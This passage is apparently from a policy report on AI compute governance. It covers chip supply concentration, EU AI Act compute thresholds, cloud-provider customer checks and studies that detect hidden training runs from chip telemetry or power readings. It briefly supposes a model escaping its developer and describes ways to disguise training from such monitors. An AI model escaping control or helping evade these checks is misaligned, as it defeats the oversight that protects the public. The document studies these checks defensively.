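TSMC's lead remains large. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives it 72.5% of the revenue from making chips for other companies in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC. These figures include simple chips for household goods, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI chips. TSMC faces some competition at the most advanced level. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung brought out chips made with the newest "2 nm" processes before TSMC did, though these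 were processors for laptops and phones.

Nvidia's position has weakened more. Sastry and colleagues put its share of the market for data-centre GPUs at over 90%, but that measure leaves out chips such as Google's TPUs. Nvidia supplies a little over 60% of the computing power when all types of AI chip are counted. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that quarterly shipments of TPUs doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is about a third of Nvidia's average quarterly output this year, on Epoch AI's estimates. A regulator that relied on Nvidia alone would miss a growing share of the market. However, TSMC's factories are full of orders for both GPUs and custom AI chips, so manufacturing is still concentrated there despite the competition among designers.

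Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### Chinese chips

China is trying to build its own supply chain, and its progress will help determine how long this concentration lasts. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips and SMIC makes many of them. Export controls prevent SMIC from buying EUV machines, so it uses older equipment and exposes each layer several times to get finer patterns. SMIC's process is slower and more expensive, and it fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its new chips.

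Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips, which are equal to 23 million H100s. The immediate constraint is memory. Huawei has relied on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* also concludes that Huawei can't catch up, and argues for keeping the American controls.

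The analyst firm Futurum disagrees. Its *Escape Velocity* predicts that Chinese AI processors will break free of foreign constraints in 2027 or 2028, citing a rise in Huawei's quarterly AI chip revenue from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion in late 2025. Revenue is weak evidence of independence, however, because Huawei's main chip in 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. The late 2025 figure also looks high, since Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) gives $7.5 billion for the whole of 2025. Epoch AI's forecast is more persuasive because it is based on the supply of parts, though a breakthrough in Chinese memory or lithography would undermine it.

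China can weaken foreign control without matching Nvidia's total output, because a single developer needs only enough chips for its own model. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has reported training a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this case.

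Supply-chain concentration is therefore the least durable of the four properties. Chinese chips are as physical and countable as American ones, and the Chinese government could regulate them. But as Chinese production grows, other countries lose the ability to decide whether Chinese developers get chips.

### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium, another physical input to a powerful technology. Miners dig up uranium ore and process it into a powder called yellowcake. Enrichment plants then raise the share of the isotope that sustains a nuclear reaction, slightly for power stations or much further for weapons. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models of lower or higher capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and their products can be useful or dangerous.

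The comparison with nuclear material is encouraging because governments have controlled it with some success. They track who produces it and where it goes, and they use export controls, serial numbers, remote monitoring and international inspections. North Korea still obtained nuclear weapons, partly through illegal trade, but no terrorist group has used one. Compute has the advantage of a more concentrated supply chain. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making AI chips depend on one company.

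But the comparison between chips and uranium fails in several ways, most of which Sastry and colleagues point out. A chip is more like the centrifuge that enriches uranium than the uranium itself, because training does not turn the chip into the product. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards can't find them with a radiation detector and inspectors can't use radiation to check a declaration. Highly enriched uranium also has few uses, whereas a capable model has many, so restrictions on AI burden ordinary users more.

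The comparison between compute and nuclear material is weakest once a model has been published. Anyone with moderate skill can then use the model without the chips needed to train it, whereas someone with a published bomb design still needs enriched material. Nuclear controls can therefore remain effective after a leak of information in a way that controls on training compute cannot. The compute needed for a given AI capability has also fallen steadily from year to year, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb.

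Governments built the nuclear rules over decades, mostly in response to crises, and the result is a patchwork. Sastry and colleagues conclude that AI needs controls in place before dangerous models are widely available, but the nuclear case gives little reason to expect governments to act that early.

### From "can" to "should"

The evidence largely supports the claim that governments can govern compute, at least for the largest training runs. The claim that they should also depends on the fourth premise, that rules on the use of finished models would not be enough. Sastry and colleagues defend this premise partly on the grounds that models are easy to copy. They also argue that a model can do great harm without being widely used. It might help one person design a pathogen, or escape from the company that built it before any customer has seen it. Someone who thinks such harms very unlikely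 could accept the whole argument about chips and still prefer to regulate the use of finished models.

Accepting the fourth premise does not by itself justify any particular rule. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, call compute governance "a double-edged sword" and write that "some things are better ungoverned". A government that could cut off a reckless developer could also cut off a critic or a foreign competitor, which is why the 2024 report proposes safeguards. A licence for large training runs might be enforceable and still harm competition more than it improves safety. The four properties of compute make such a licence practical, but to judge whether it is worthwhile, a government would need to know how often it would stop a dangerous model, how many harmless ones it would delay, and what the checks would cost.

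## Do training-compute thresholds pick out the risky models?

Compute thresholds have gone further into law than any other kind of compute governance. A developer whose model exceeds a set amount of training compute takes on extra duties. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. An American executive order set one at 10^26 in October 2023, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It is hard to say how well either threshold separates risky models from the rest, because there is no agreed list of risky models to check it against. The debate is mostly about how closely compute and risk are related, and how much regulation that relationship justifies.

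### A first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), who both worked at GovAI, made the most detailed case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They argued that regulators should use a threshold to choose which models to examine, then use the examination to decide which safeguards the developer needs. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. Some precautions, such as protecting the model from theft, could apply from the start if the developer could drop them once tests showed they were unnecessary.

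Other regulators also use thresholds to decide what needs closer assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society. The US Environmental Protection Agency studies the ecological risk of a contaminant in detail only if its concentration exceeds a set level.

Heim and Koessler gave six reasons for using compute as the filter:

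- It gives some indication of risk, since models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.
- It is cheap to calculate.
- Developers can estimate it before training begins, so duties can apply during training.
- Cloud companies and other outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design or data.
- It rises with cost, so a high threshold spares small companies. Assuming a low rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^25 operations at about $7 million and 10^26 at about $70 million.
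- It is hard to evade. A developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas it could lower its score on a particular test without losing much capability.

They also advised against relying on compute alone, because it is linked to risk in three steps and errors accumulate across them. Compute predicts loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Loss predicts capability, though larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks. Capability predicts risk, but risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society can cope with an attack or a failure. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each step were a linear correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

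Training compute may be a good enough guide for choosing which models to test, but it is a poor basis for banning one. Heim and Koessler therefore wanted most AI rules to ignore compute. A biased recruitment system or a model that reveals private data harms people however much compute went into it.

### The European rules

The EU uses two compute thresholds. The lower one helps to determine whether a model is "general-purpose". SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) explains that under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Providers of these models have transparency and copyright duties.

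The higher figure, 10^25 FLOP, is in Article 51 of the AI Act itself. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high impact capabilities", and they class such a model as posing systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware secure.

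The model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, whose compute came to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is well above the lower figure but only 63% of the way to the higher one. If its developer doubled both the parameters and the data, the compute would quadruple:

C ≈ 6 × (1.4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The larger model's training compute is 2.5 times the threshold. Training it on the same 2,000 H100s would take about a year instead of three months. Doubling only the parameters or only the data would give about 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also over the threshold but close enough for measurement error to matter. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, and an estimate 30% too low would put this model at about 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold.

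Many European companies adapt other developers' models instead of training their own. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, which exempts nearly all of these companies. Heim and Koessler reported that fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, usually takes about 1% of the compute of the main training phase. The highest share they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. But they cited research suggesting that improvements made after the main phase can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A company could therefore make a model considerably more capable while using far less than a third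 of the original compute.

When notifying the Commission, a provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that its model's particular characteristics make it an exception. The Commission can reject arguments that lack enough support. It can also designate a model as a systemic risk itself. The provider can then request a reassessment after six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, but it needs detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider has to wait another six months before trying again.

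The Commission can also use its designation power to deal with risky models below the threshold. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that only one of the criteria the Commission considers, which are listed in an annex to the Act, concerns compute. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes designating ESM3, a model that generates proteins. ESM3's training took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, but the annex allows the Commission to consider the type of data a model handles, such as biological sequences. An obstacle is that a model that generates proteins does not clearly fit the guidelines' usual test for a general-purpose model, which is about language, images and video.

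ESM3 illustrates the mistake that a compute threshold most easily leads to, which is missing a risky model that falls below it. A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission, but if a model falls below it, someone has to notice the model and persuade the Commission to act.

### Hooker's criticism

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at Cohere, a company that sells language models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is very uncertain and changes quickly. She thought thresholds like the existing ones would probably fail to reduce risk, and that governments had given little evidence for choosing 10^25 or 10^26.

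Hooker pointed out that small new models often outperform much larger old ones. Falcon 180B, released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters. Llama 3 8B, released a year later, has 8 billion and did better on standard tests. The smaller model trained on more text, about 15 trillion tokens against 3.5 trillion, but its training compute was still only about a fifth of Falcon's by the 6ND formula. Better data explains some of this progress. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or have a model use more compute when it answers a question.

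Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misdescribed both the existing laws and the purpose of a threshold. They agreed with Hooker, whom they cited, that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, but thought it adequate for a first filter. They also expected the relationship between compute and risk to weaken gradually, giving regulators time to adjust. Erben and colleagues added that AI companies have tended to use efficiency gains to build more capable models rather than to cut their compute. If so, the most advanced models will stay above the threshold even as older capabilities come to need less compute.

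The two sides are partly concerned with different dangers. If the danger comes from the most advanced models, because nobody yet knows what they can do, Hooker's example matters little. Falcon 180B and Llama 3 8B were both below 10^25 FLOP, and neither was the most capable model of its time. But if the danger is a particular ability, such as helping a novice to make a pathogen, the compute needed for it will fall until models below the threshold have it too, and a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models every year.

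The Act does not clearly choose between these aims. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, a standard that rises as models improve, but it uses a fixed compute threshold to identify them. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in 2023 may no longer be among the most advanced today, but it would still be above the threshold.

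Later evidence has supported Hooker's view that the relationship is changing. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, wrote in 2025 that capability had become less correlated with the compute used in the main training phase. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training to improve its reasoning. Erben and colleagues also found that compute helps predict average performance across many tasks but does not reliably predict performance on any single task.

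Heim's advice on what to count also changed. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training phase, because later training used so little compute. A year later, Erben and colleagues recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to setting the released model's parameters, with specific exceptions. This broader count still leaves out the compute a model uses after release. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that this compute can help a model below the threshold perform at the level of models above it.

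### How many models cross the line

A fixed threshold also covers more models each year because training runs are growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), a study from a GovAI fellowship, forecasts how many models such thresholds will cover.

They first estimated how fast the total compute used for AI would grow. They took a weighted average of one source's projection of 3.4-fold a year and the historical growth in training compute of 6.3-fold a year, with three times as much weight on the projection. This gave a central estimate of 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of the total would go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, models at least a tenth the size of the year's largest used about 90% of training compute,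 and models between a hundredth and a tenth of its size used most of the rest.

The forecast also depends on what share of the year's training compute goes into the largest run. The smaller that share, the more companies can build comparable models. Kumar and Manning ran the forecast 1,000 times, varying the share between about 5% and 50% along with the growth rate. The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

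| Training compute | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell within its 90% intervals. They had built the forecasting model with data from the same years, so this is weaker evidence for the forecast than they claim when they call it considerable. The 2024 figure is a slightly better test. They predicted 23 models above 10^25 FLOP and 24 were found, although they had fixed the size of that year's largest model in advance.

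By mid-April 2025, Epoch AI had counted 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, including two above 10^26. Six of the 30 had been released in the previous two months. At that rate of three a month, the count above 10^25 would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, which is above the median forecast but within the forecast interval. Epoch AI knows of no model above 10^27. The median forecast for that threshold is two models by the end of 2026, and the interval starts at zero.

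The AI Act could cover fewer or more models than these figures suggest. Some of the models counted will never be on sale in Europe, and those that only make images or video may not count as general-purpose. But the forecast leaves out modified models, and its main data source includes only notable models, such as those that are widely used or expensive to train.

### Moving the line

Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold without a new Act, through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. Deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold is harder. Erben and colleagues explain that more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, since the same capabilities take less compute each year. But society may learn to cope with capabilities that were once dangerous, and a regulator can properly examine only a limited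 number of models, which are both reasons to raise it.

A study published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 would include many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The change was meant to let the regulator concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and the threshold would be reviewed twice a year. The Centre did not adopt the study's views.

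If Kumar and Manning are right, the higher figure would not meet that aim for long. Their median forecast is 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028. The threshold could be raised again at twice-yearly reviews, but developers plan large training runs well ahead and would not know which rules would apply.

Both studies also discuss a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover about 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028, although the 90% intervals run from 6 to 35. The largest known run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25, and the enlarged model in the example above would be exempt. A moving threshold gives the regulator a steadier workload, but it makes sense only if models that were once the most advanced have become safe enough to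 ignore. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret.

The Commission has been slow to decide what to do about its compute threshold. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same note gave low priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk, which the Commission would need to find dangerous models below the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had called for an update, that the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) still gave 10^25 as the current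 figure.

### Who should set thresholds

GovAI and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed experts on thresholds in autumn 2024 (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). They invited 379 people, mainly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

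Survey respondents firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed governments doing so alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). The statement that conflicts of interest can influence the process had the second-highest agreement in the survey (1.54).

Participants largely shared Heim and Koessler's position on compute. They agreed that compute thresholds should not be the only test of whether a system's risk is unacceptable (1.20), and somewhat agreed that they could identify systems for further scrutiny (0.68). But they were close to neutral on whether any thresholds should be defined by compute (0.28), and no other statement divided them more. Private-sector participants were less keen on using compute even to identify systems for further scrutiny, averaging −0.17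 against 0.79 for the others.

Participants much preferred thresholds based on capabilities (1.13). They also agreed that the weaknesses of current tests make such thresholds hard to set and apply (1.21), and they most wanted any threshold to be verifiable by outsiders (1.56). These preferences conflict because compute is easier to verify than capability. The results are suggestive at best, since only 116 people finished the questionnaire, Heim and Koessler's paper was part of the background to it, and participants were never directly asked whether thresholds are a good idea.

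### Other yardsticks

A capability threshold applies when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack unaided. This is closer to what regulators care about than compute is, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds in their safety policies. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and good tests are expensive. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute first, to select models, and then capability tests, to decide what to do about them. They also considered "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in algorithms. This would answer part of Hooker's criticism, but it is much harder to measure than plain compute.

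Another option is to count users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, also written for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. This measure suits harms that grow with popularity, such as bias in a model that millions consult. It would not help identify a model that one person uses to design a weapon, and developers can't know the number of users before release.

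In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies that spend very large amounts on AI research and development, instead of regulating individual models. Such a rule would still work if developers changed their training methods, and it could cover everything a company does, including its use of unreleased models. But it would miss a small company with a dangerous model. A 2025 California law combines the two approaches by reserving its strictest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

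Training compute roughly indicates a company's size, but less so every year. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power per dollar of machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP, which cost $7 million in 2024, would cost about $3.5 million now, so the threshold covers steadily smaller companies. A revenue test like California's prevents this.

A threshold could also use perplexity, a common measure of how well a language model predicts text:

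perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

Here the loss for each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Perplexity directly measures loss, which training compute only predicts. It would therefore reflect improvements in algorithms or data that a count of operations misses. Using perplexity would not make the links from loss to capability, or from capability to risk, any more certain.

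A limit on perplexity could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. This training can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. Compute thresholds are harder to evade this way if the regulator counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, as the Commission does.

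## What could cloud providers check and report?

Compute thresholds rely heavily on developers' honesty, since developers estimate and report their own training compute. But when a developer rents chips, the supplier keeps its own records of how many the developer used and for how long. Several researchers have therefore proposed that cloud companies and other compute providers check who their largest customers are and tell governments about some of them.

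### Know Your Customer

Know Your Customer (KYC) rules require banks to establish who their customers are before serving them and to report suspicious activity to the authorities. Microsoft had already suggested a similar approach for AI when *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) set out a scheme for the United States. The scheme was partly a response to a gap in US export controls, under which Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still legally rent them over the internet.

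The scheme would cover any provider with enough AI chips to take a customer past a set amount of compute. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models of 2023, which only a handful of developers had reached. It would work as follows:

1. The provider keeps a running total of each customer's compute. Large orders are usually obvious from the contract. For the rest, the provider sets warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.
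2. Before a customer reaches the threshold, the provider establishes its identity. It records proof of incorporation, the directors, and the "beneficial owners", who are the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. It then checks these details against government registers.
3. The customer explains in general terms what it wants the compute for, and whether it will sublet any. The provider watches for use that does not fit, such as signs of training by a customer that said it would only run a finished model.
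4. The provider compares the customer with a government list of warning signs. These might include a place on a sanctions list, close ties to a country of concern, money of unclear origin, or a request for far more compute than today's leading models need. It reports matches to the government and keeps the other records in case investigators need them.
5. If a customer reaches the threshold without completing the check, the provider cuts off its access. The government could also order a provider to stop serving a customer that breaks the rules, and fine providers that deliberately ignore the scheme.

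Providers would report customers who matched a warning sign, but wouldn't necessarily refuse to serve them. Egan and Heim wanted providers to refuse large amounts of compute to organisations on the Entity List, the American register of restricted foreign buyers, unless the government had granted a licence. They opposed a ban on all Chinese customers because they thought it would push those customers towards Chinese chips or other countries' clouds, where American officials couldn't monitor them. A provider can also cut off access to a rented chip at any time, while a government can't recall a chip after export.

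The history of banking suggests that such a scheme needs real penalties. American banks widely ignored a duty to report large cash transactions from 1972 until 1985, when the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reporting then rose sharply, but so did evasion, as customers split their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

### Four roles for a provider

Egan and Heim then joined six other researchers, several of them at Oxford, to consider what else providers could do. Their paper, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), proposes four roles for providers and assesses how feasible each was at the time.

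| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protect models and data from thieves | Adequate against opportunists, but not against hackers backed by a state |
| Record keeping | Keep basic records of who used how much compute | High, since providers already do this for billing |
| Verifying | Check a customer's identity, the type of workload and the compute it used | Probably feasible for large workloads, but not for details such as the training data |
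| Enforcing | Limit a customer's compute or cut it off | High for a whole account, but not for one model among several |

Keeping records takes little effort, and the provider would hand over information only when the law required it. Verifying what developers report takes more effort. For example, a developer might use enough compute to cross a reporting threshold but say it trained several small models instead of one large one. The provider would compare this account with its own data and refer any mismatch to the regulator.

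A government has to decide on a rule before anyone can enforce it. Under a mild rule, a provider would withhold compute until the customer showed that it had notified the authorities of a large training run. The same identity checks could also support much stricter rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes know-your-customer (KYC) checks among the tools for a "Compute Pause Button", which would stop all training above a set limit worldwide. People who agree on customer checks may therefore disagree about their purpose.

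All four roles depend on cloud providers, which earn money from the customers they are supposed to police. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that governments spot-check the providers and possibly license them.

### What a provider can see

To bill a customer, a provider needs to know the customer's name, address and payment details, the type and number of chips used, and the hours of use. It also monitors its machines' power consumption and the traffic between them to keep them running. Some providers record how heavily each chip is used. A customer can lie about its name, but Heim and colleagues think it would be very difficult or impossible to falsify the number of chips or hours, which the provider measures itself.

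A cloud provider does not normally see a customer's code, training data or model. Its contracts generally forbid it to look at them without permission, except for maintenance or when the law requires it. Some providers also offer "confidential computing", in which the hardware prevents even the provider from reading a customer's data.

Chip-hours are the simplest of these records to use. Take a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is what an H100 achieves at about 40% of its top speed. To reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a customer would need:

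10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds ≈ 7 million chip-hours

With 10,000 chips, that would take about 29 days.

The threshold in the former American executive order, 10^26 FLOP, would take ten times as many chip-hours. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of their top speed. This looks too high, because by the calculation above about 38,000 chips would be enough.

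A provider would have trouble overlooking such a customer. Chips are scarce enough that large users have to reserve them in advance, and an order worth tens of millions of dollars normally goes through a sales team. The customer also wants its chips close together, with fast connections between them. Egan and Heim expected nearly all customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it.

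This argument was more convincing in 2023 than it is now. A cluster of 10,000 H100s has less than 1% of the computing power of Colossus 2. A provider will still know about a customer that size, but it is likely to have many more customers that size, and a growing share of them will be running models instead of training them.

Chip-hours alone do not show what a customer used the chips for. A customer could use 7 million chip-hours for one training run at the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, for ten runs a tenth of that size, or for no training at all. With the same number of operations, a model with 70 billion parameters could process about 70 trillion tokens for its users. Even a developer that releases a single model experiments a lot first, and Egan and Heim estimate that its total compute may be two to four times that of the final training run.

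A customer's chip-hours with a cloud provider set an upper limit on the size of any model it trained there. The provider can use them to rule out that the customer crossed a threshold on its service, but not to prove that it did.

### Telling training from inference

Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider ask a large customer to declare what it is doing, then use software to compare the declaration with technical data from the machines. If the result is unclear, the provider would investigate further. They cite software that sorted AI workloads from an MIT computing cluster into ten types of model with 95% accuracy. But they warn that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

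Training and inference differ physically. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, and start again, often about once a second, and power consumption rises and falls with this cycle. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) explains that power consumption varies more randomly during inference because it depends on when users send requests. Three studies from 2026 tested whether an observer could use such differences to recognise training.

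*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that detects training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, which included training, inference and unrelated work such as video processing. The software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It missed about 1% of the training and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work, so a provider that checked 1,000 non-training workloads once would get about 30 false alarms.

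They then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and improving the software in response. The hardest disguises to detect came from an attacker who knew how the software worked. The software detected between 43% and 87% of the training when such a disguise was new to it. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on several chips, but these tests used no more than eight.

Whoever controls the machine could also falsify the readings. A cloud company can rely on them when checking a tenant, who does not control the underlying system, but a regulator cannot rely on them when checking a company that owns its data centre.

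Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by measuring from outside the chip. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even when the language models were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the chip updating the model's parameters.

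They also recorded four kinds of disguised training. For three of the four, software that had learned from the other three recognised the disguise at least 99% of the time. For the hardest disguise, the rate was between 48% and 88%, and an additional rule raised it to at least 98%. All four disguises slowed training, by between 28% and 69%. These results are encouraging, but they come from one chip, and attaching a probe to every chip in a large data centre would take considerable work.

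A meter on the power supply of a whole building would be more practical. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the readings of such a meter and developed a method that tracks the rhythm of training as it speeds up and slows down. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still detected 87% of runs disguised this way. In small experiments on a real chip, the most effective disguises increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93% to 267%.

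A developer might accept that expense for a small secret project, but for a frontier model it could cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. However, the power readings came from a mathematical model of a data centre, and Kimpson and colleagues note that other equipment with a regular cycle could set off the alarm. None of the three studies observed a real training run on thousands of chips, so their accuracy figures may not hold in a commercial data centre.

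Changes in how developers train models could also make the task harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become less distinct. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model spends much of its training producing answers, which is the same computation as inference. A provider would have to keep testing its software on current training methods.

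### Ways around the checks

A developer could divide its work among several providers so that none sees the whole. Heim and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because each generation of leading models needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If governments set the threshold just above what the current generation uses, a developer of the next one would need about ten providers to stay below it at each, and few companies have that much capacity. Providers should record how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total, because a very high rate suggests a large training run even if the customer soon leaves.

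This reply is weaker for a threshold that has stayed the same while models have grown. The largest known training run used about 50 times the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer that wanted to go only slightly above the threshold could divide the work among a few cloud providers. To detect this, the providers would have to compare their records, which American competition law may restrict. Egan and Heim point out that the authorities have allowed companies to share information about cyberattacks, and that cryptographic methods can identify a shared customer without revealing the rest of each company's customer list.

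Customer checks also do little about developers that own their data centres. Google and Meta train models on their own chips, and SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2. In other cases the provider has invested in its customer, as Amazon has in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the provider and customer then have a strong incentive to report falsely. They recommend treating a company's internal use like a customer's, rewarding employees who report violations, and possibly sending inspectors.

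The October 2023 executive order required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster with a top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. But a cluster just below that limit, running at 40% of its top speed, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Regulators would need a much lower limit to find every company able to train a model above either threshold. For these companies, an outside power meter may be more useful than a customer check, because its readings do not depend on the owner's honesty.

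If a country acts alone, customers can avoid scrutiny by renting chips from foreign providers. Egan and Heim propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering and lists countries that fall short. The United States and its allies could also refuse to sell advanced chips to countries without similar rules, although this threat will weaken as Chinese chips improve. Privacy law is another obstacle, because European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that an American provider could instead report a customer to an allied government in the customer's own country.

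Cost is a less persuasive objection if the scheme stays narrow. Preventing financial crime cost American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022, but they check millions of ordinary customers. Egan and Heim wanted to check only a few companies, all of which spend millions of dollars on compute and have already given their banks much of the same information. The number of companies that would need checking has probably grown since 2023, partly because a trigger based on chip-hours also covers companies that only run models. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of checks but leave more training runs unexamined.

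### The American rule and its European counterparts

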